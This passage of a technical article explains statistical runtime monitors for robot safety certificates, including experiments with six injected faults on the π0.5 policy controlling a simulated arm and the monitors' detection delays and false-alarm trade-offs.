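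In the third benchmark, the researchers trained both the policy and the barrier from samples, and the barrier was invalid from the start. Without a monitor, 42.9 per cent of runs became unsafe. Ending each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so the monitor caught slightly less than half of the failures in time. The 22.7 per cent figure counts a stopped run as safe from then on, which assumes an intervention that can hold the system where it is. The evidence typically took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms in runs limited to 100 steps.

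On both invalid barriers, the adaptive bet with the patient setting raised the alarm rate above 5 per cent for 78 to 80 per cent of start states, compared with 18 to 24 per cent when the monitor always bet the maximum. Mixtures of several fixed bets did no better than the maximum bet, because they lost evidence whenever B fell.

### Six faults on a simulated robot arm

The last experiment monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action policy from the company Physical Intelligence. This kind of policy is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the experiment, it controlled a simulated arm in the LIBERO benchmark. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

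Cao, Wu and colleagues trained one barrier per task on 20 runs without faults and 120 artificial unsafe states. They then introduced six faults that were absent from the training data. Four faults rotated the arm's horizontal commands by a fixed angle, and one of these also had a dead zone in which small commands had no effect. In the other two, a constant force pushed the hand. They tested each fault in 30 runs of up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. After an alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its brakes.

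| Fault | Runs | Left workspace, no stop | Left workspace, with stop | Runs with an alarm | Tasks completed, no stop | Tasks completed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | – |
| Turned by 90° | 30 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 23 |
| Turned by 137° | 30 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Turned by 180° | 30 | 24 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| Turned by 90°, dead zone | 30 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 20 |
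| Force of 10 N | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Force of 25 N | 30 | 20 | 7 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| All faults | 180 | 83 | 19 | 137 | 12 | 101 |

The stop reduced the number of faulty runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180. Since only 83 would have left without it, at least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside. Most of those runs would have failed at their task anyway, but the stop prevented two completions under the weaker force, which reduced the total from 12 to 10.

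To restore the task, the researchers corrected the policy's commands without changing the network. They used three further runs with the fault to fit a linear model of how far the hand moves for a given command, and the program inverts this model to compute the corrected command. If the fault turns every command by 90 degrees, the corrected command points 90 degrees the other way. With this correction, the arm completed 101 runs and left the workspace in one.

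The researchers chose the early setting with α = 10 per cent because they considered a missed exit serious. The threshold starts at 3.7 instead of 10, which raises the limit on the false-alarm rate from 10 to about 27 per cent. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, a result compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The 27 per cent limit depends on the barriers satisfying condition 3 when there is no fault, which nobody has proved.

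The barriers take 134 numbers directly from the simulator, including the positions of all objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras. An estimation error that grows during a run could raise B without any change in the arm's motion, and an error that hides the arm's motion could keep B low. The experiment did not include faulty observations. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem, since each check took 0.43 ms of a 50 ms control step.

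### Exits too fast for the evidence

Most of the missed exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds. They occurred mainly when the stronger force pushed the arm during the drawer task and when the commands for the bowl task were rotated by 137 or 180 degrees.

Suppose M is multiplied by 1.05 at every step. With a constant threshold of 10, the alarm comes at step 48, because 1.05⁴⁷ is 9.9 and 1.05⁴⁸ is 10.4. By then, an arm that leaves at step 37 has been outside for half a second. The same evidence triggers the alarm at step 29 with the early setting and at step 102 with the patient one. With the early setting, catching an exit at step 35 requires the evidence to grow by an average of at least 4.1 per cent a step from the start of the run.

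The experiments show the same trade-off. The table covers the 180 faulty runs. The warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the exit when the robot does not stop.

| Setting | Threshold, start to end | False-alarm limit | Runs with an alarm | Left workspace, with stop | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 76% | 19 | 52 steps |
| Standard | 10 throughout | 10% | 73% | 40 | 64 steps |
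| Patient | 546 to 10 | 10% | 35% | 65 | 50.5 steps |

The median warning was longer in the standard setting because the median covers only exits that had an alarm beforehand, and the standard setting missed more of the fast exits. Its alarms cannot have come earlier, because its threshold is higher. When the early setting raised an alarm before an exit, it typically left 2.6 seconds to stop the arm.

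Early alarms reduced the data available for the correction because they ended the runs that supplied it. In the bowl task with commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, the early setting left 94 and 85 recorded steps, and the corrected arm completed 1 of 20 runs. With the standard setting, which left 141 and 115 steps, it completed 16 of 20.

### Runs that approach danger without an alarm

An alarm means that the observed motion has become hard to reconcile with condition 3, so the certificate has lost its statistical support. Cao, Wu and colleagues stress that the monitor does not predict harm, and the system may or may not be close to danger when an alarm occurs. In the oscillator's case, the monitor raised thousands of alarms although the system never became unsafe.

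The opposite case, in which the arm is at risk but the monitor raises no alarm, is more dangerous. A valid barrier with B = 0.05 at the start permits up to 5 per cent of runs to become unsafe by chance, so one such run is not evidence against the barrier. The arm could also hover at the edge of its workspace, where B is high but steady. M would hardly change because the increments would be close to zero, yet one more push could carry the arm outside. An additional alarm on the value of B would cover this case but cause more interruptions near the edge.

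The false-alarm limit does not bound how often the monitor misses a failure of condition 3, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the limit. Cao, Wu and colleagues measure detection only by experiment and leave a theory of detection delay to future work.

### How long a small violation can stay hidden

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, provide such a bound for a similar betting monitor. Their certificates can also concern reaching a target, in which case the function has to fall by a set amount on average. The monitor scores each step by how much the certificate rose above what was allowed, divided by the largest possible fall. If the average score is at least ε throughout a violation, and no single score is above 1, a fixed bet of ε/2 detects the violation with a probability of at least 1 − γ within

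N = (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ))

observations, rounded up. Here δ is the limit on false alarms, and ρ is the capital behind this bet when the violation begins. A violation a quarter as strong can therefore take 16 times as many observations to detect.

Their experiments included a linear system whose controller weakened. When it lost 20 per cent of its strength, three versions of the monitor detected the violation in all 50 runs, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. At the arm's 20 steps a second, even the shortest median delay would last more than a minute. When the controller lost 5 per cent, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each version detected this in fewer than half of the runs. The arm's faults were much easier to detect because they were drastic, such as reversing every horizontal command.

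A violation may also occur only in some states. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a robot that slips more often on one stretch of a hill and moves normally elsewhere. The arm's monitor relies on recent increments, which are of little use when the robot returns to that stretch after a long absence. One version of their monitor therefore gives more weight to past scores from nearby states. In a simulated building with an 8 per cent loss of heating, this version detected the violation in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 3,043 observations, while the other two versions never detected it. Giving more weight to recent scores worked better for a temporary fault, so Giacobbe and colleagues divide the starting capital among several bets.

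### Changes that cancel out

A monitor can miss some changes because of what it measures. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe a robot moving along a line. The model gives each move a 65 to 85 per cent chance of success. An unexpected wind raises this to 95 per cent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 per cent for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75 per cent of moves succeed overall, which is in the middle of the expected range, so a monitor that records only successes and failures can't detect the wind.

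A monitor that also uses the direction of each move can detect the wind. It can multiply M by 1.1 after a successful move to the right and by 0.4 after a failed one. Under the model, the expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the false-alarm limit holds. With the wind, M grows by about 4.6 per cent per move to the right on average and reaches 20 after roughly 67 moves to the right. Kurečka and colleagues show that the limit holds as long as the expected factor of each bet does not exceed 1 under the model. Engineers can therefore choose any measurements and any learning method to speed up detection.

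A barrier monitor reduces the whole state to B, so it misses any change that leaves the average of B the same. This is partly an advantage for safety, because a change that never breaks condition 3 leaves the guarantee intact. But condition 3 must hold at every state, and a rise in B at some states can cancel out a fall at others in the average, just as the effect of the wind does not show in the overall success rate.

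### Testing that a margin is large enough

The arm's monitor treats the barrier as valid until the evidence counts against it. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, the robot instead starts with a safety margin that engineers know is large enough, and may switch to a smaller one only after evidence that it suffices. The hypothesis being tested is that, at every step, the model's error has at least a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the smaller margin. To measure the evidence against this hypothesis, the test multiplies a score by 1.05 after each step where the error stays within that margin and by 0.55 after each step where it doesn't.

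After 62 steps without an excessive error, the score passes 20 and the robot may rely on the margin. One excessive error cancels the evidence from about 12 good steps. Ville's inequality now limits the probability of the more dangerous mistake, relying on a margin that was too small throughout the test. A slow test is less dangerous because it only keeps the robot operating cautiously for longer.

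The result shows only that the risk was below 10 per cent at some moment during the test, and the risk may have risen since. The method therefore needs an upper bound on how quickly the risk can grow as the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances change. If the risk could have grown too much within that bound, the robot returns to the large margin until a newer test succeeds. In a simulated maze, the best version reached the goal in 51.3 seconds on average, compared with 54.4 seconds for the large margin alone.

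### Monitors without a certificate

Other recent monitors for vision-language-action policies look for signs of failure instead of using a barrier. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if the policy's successive plans contradict each other or if the network's internal signals look unusual. Its tests included six tasks with real robots. Such a monitor can use the policy's own signals without needing the positions of all objects, but its alarms aren't tied to a stated safety claim.

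The arm's monitor needs no recorded failures, but it offers no guarantee about how many failures it detects early. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets its thresholds to control both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures detected early, which requires recorded failures labeled with the time each one began.

A good detector can still make a robot slower. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state at many points during runs of π0.5 and another policy, then restarted from each point with different responses. In one set of 481 runs, 66 failed. By the researchers' threshold for recoverability, 14 of the failed runs had at least one saved point from which the policy could recover by itself. That number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery movement was also available.

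Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when it is worth stopping the robot and starting again after an alarm. Stopping a doomed run saves the rest of its time, while a false alarm forces a reset and a new attempt. In that set, successful runs outnumbered failed ones by more than six to one, so false alarms had far more opportunities to occur. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the conditions they tested. The limit of 27 per cent for the arm's early setting is far above this. Their calculation covers only the time and resets needed to complete the task. If leaving the workspace could injure someone or break the arm, a much higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable.
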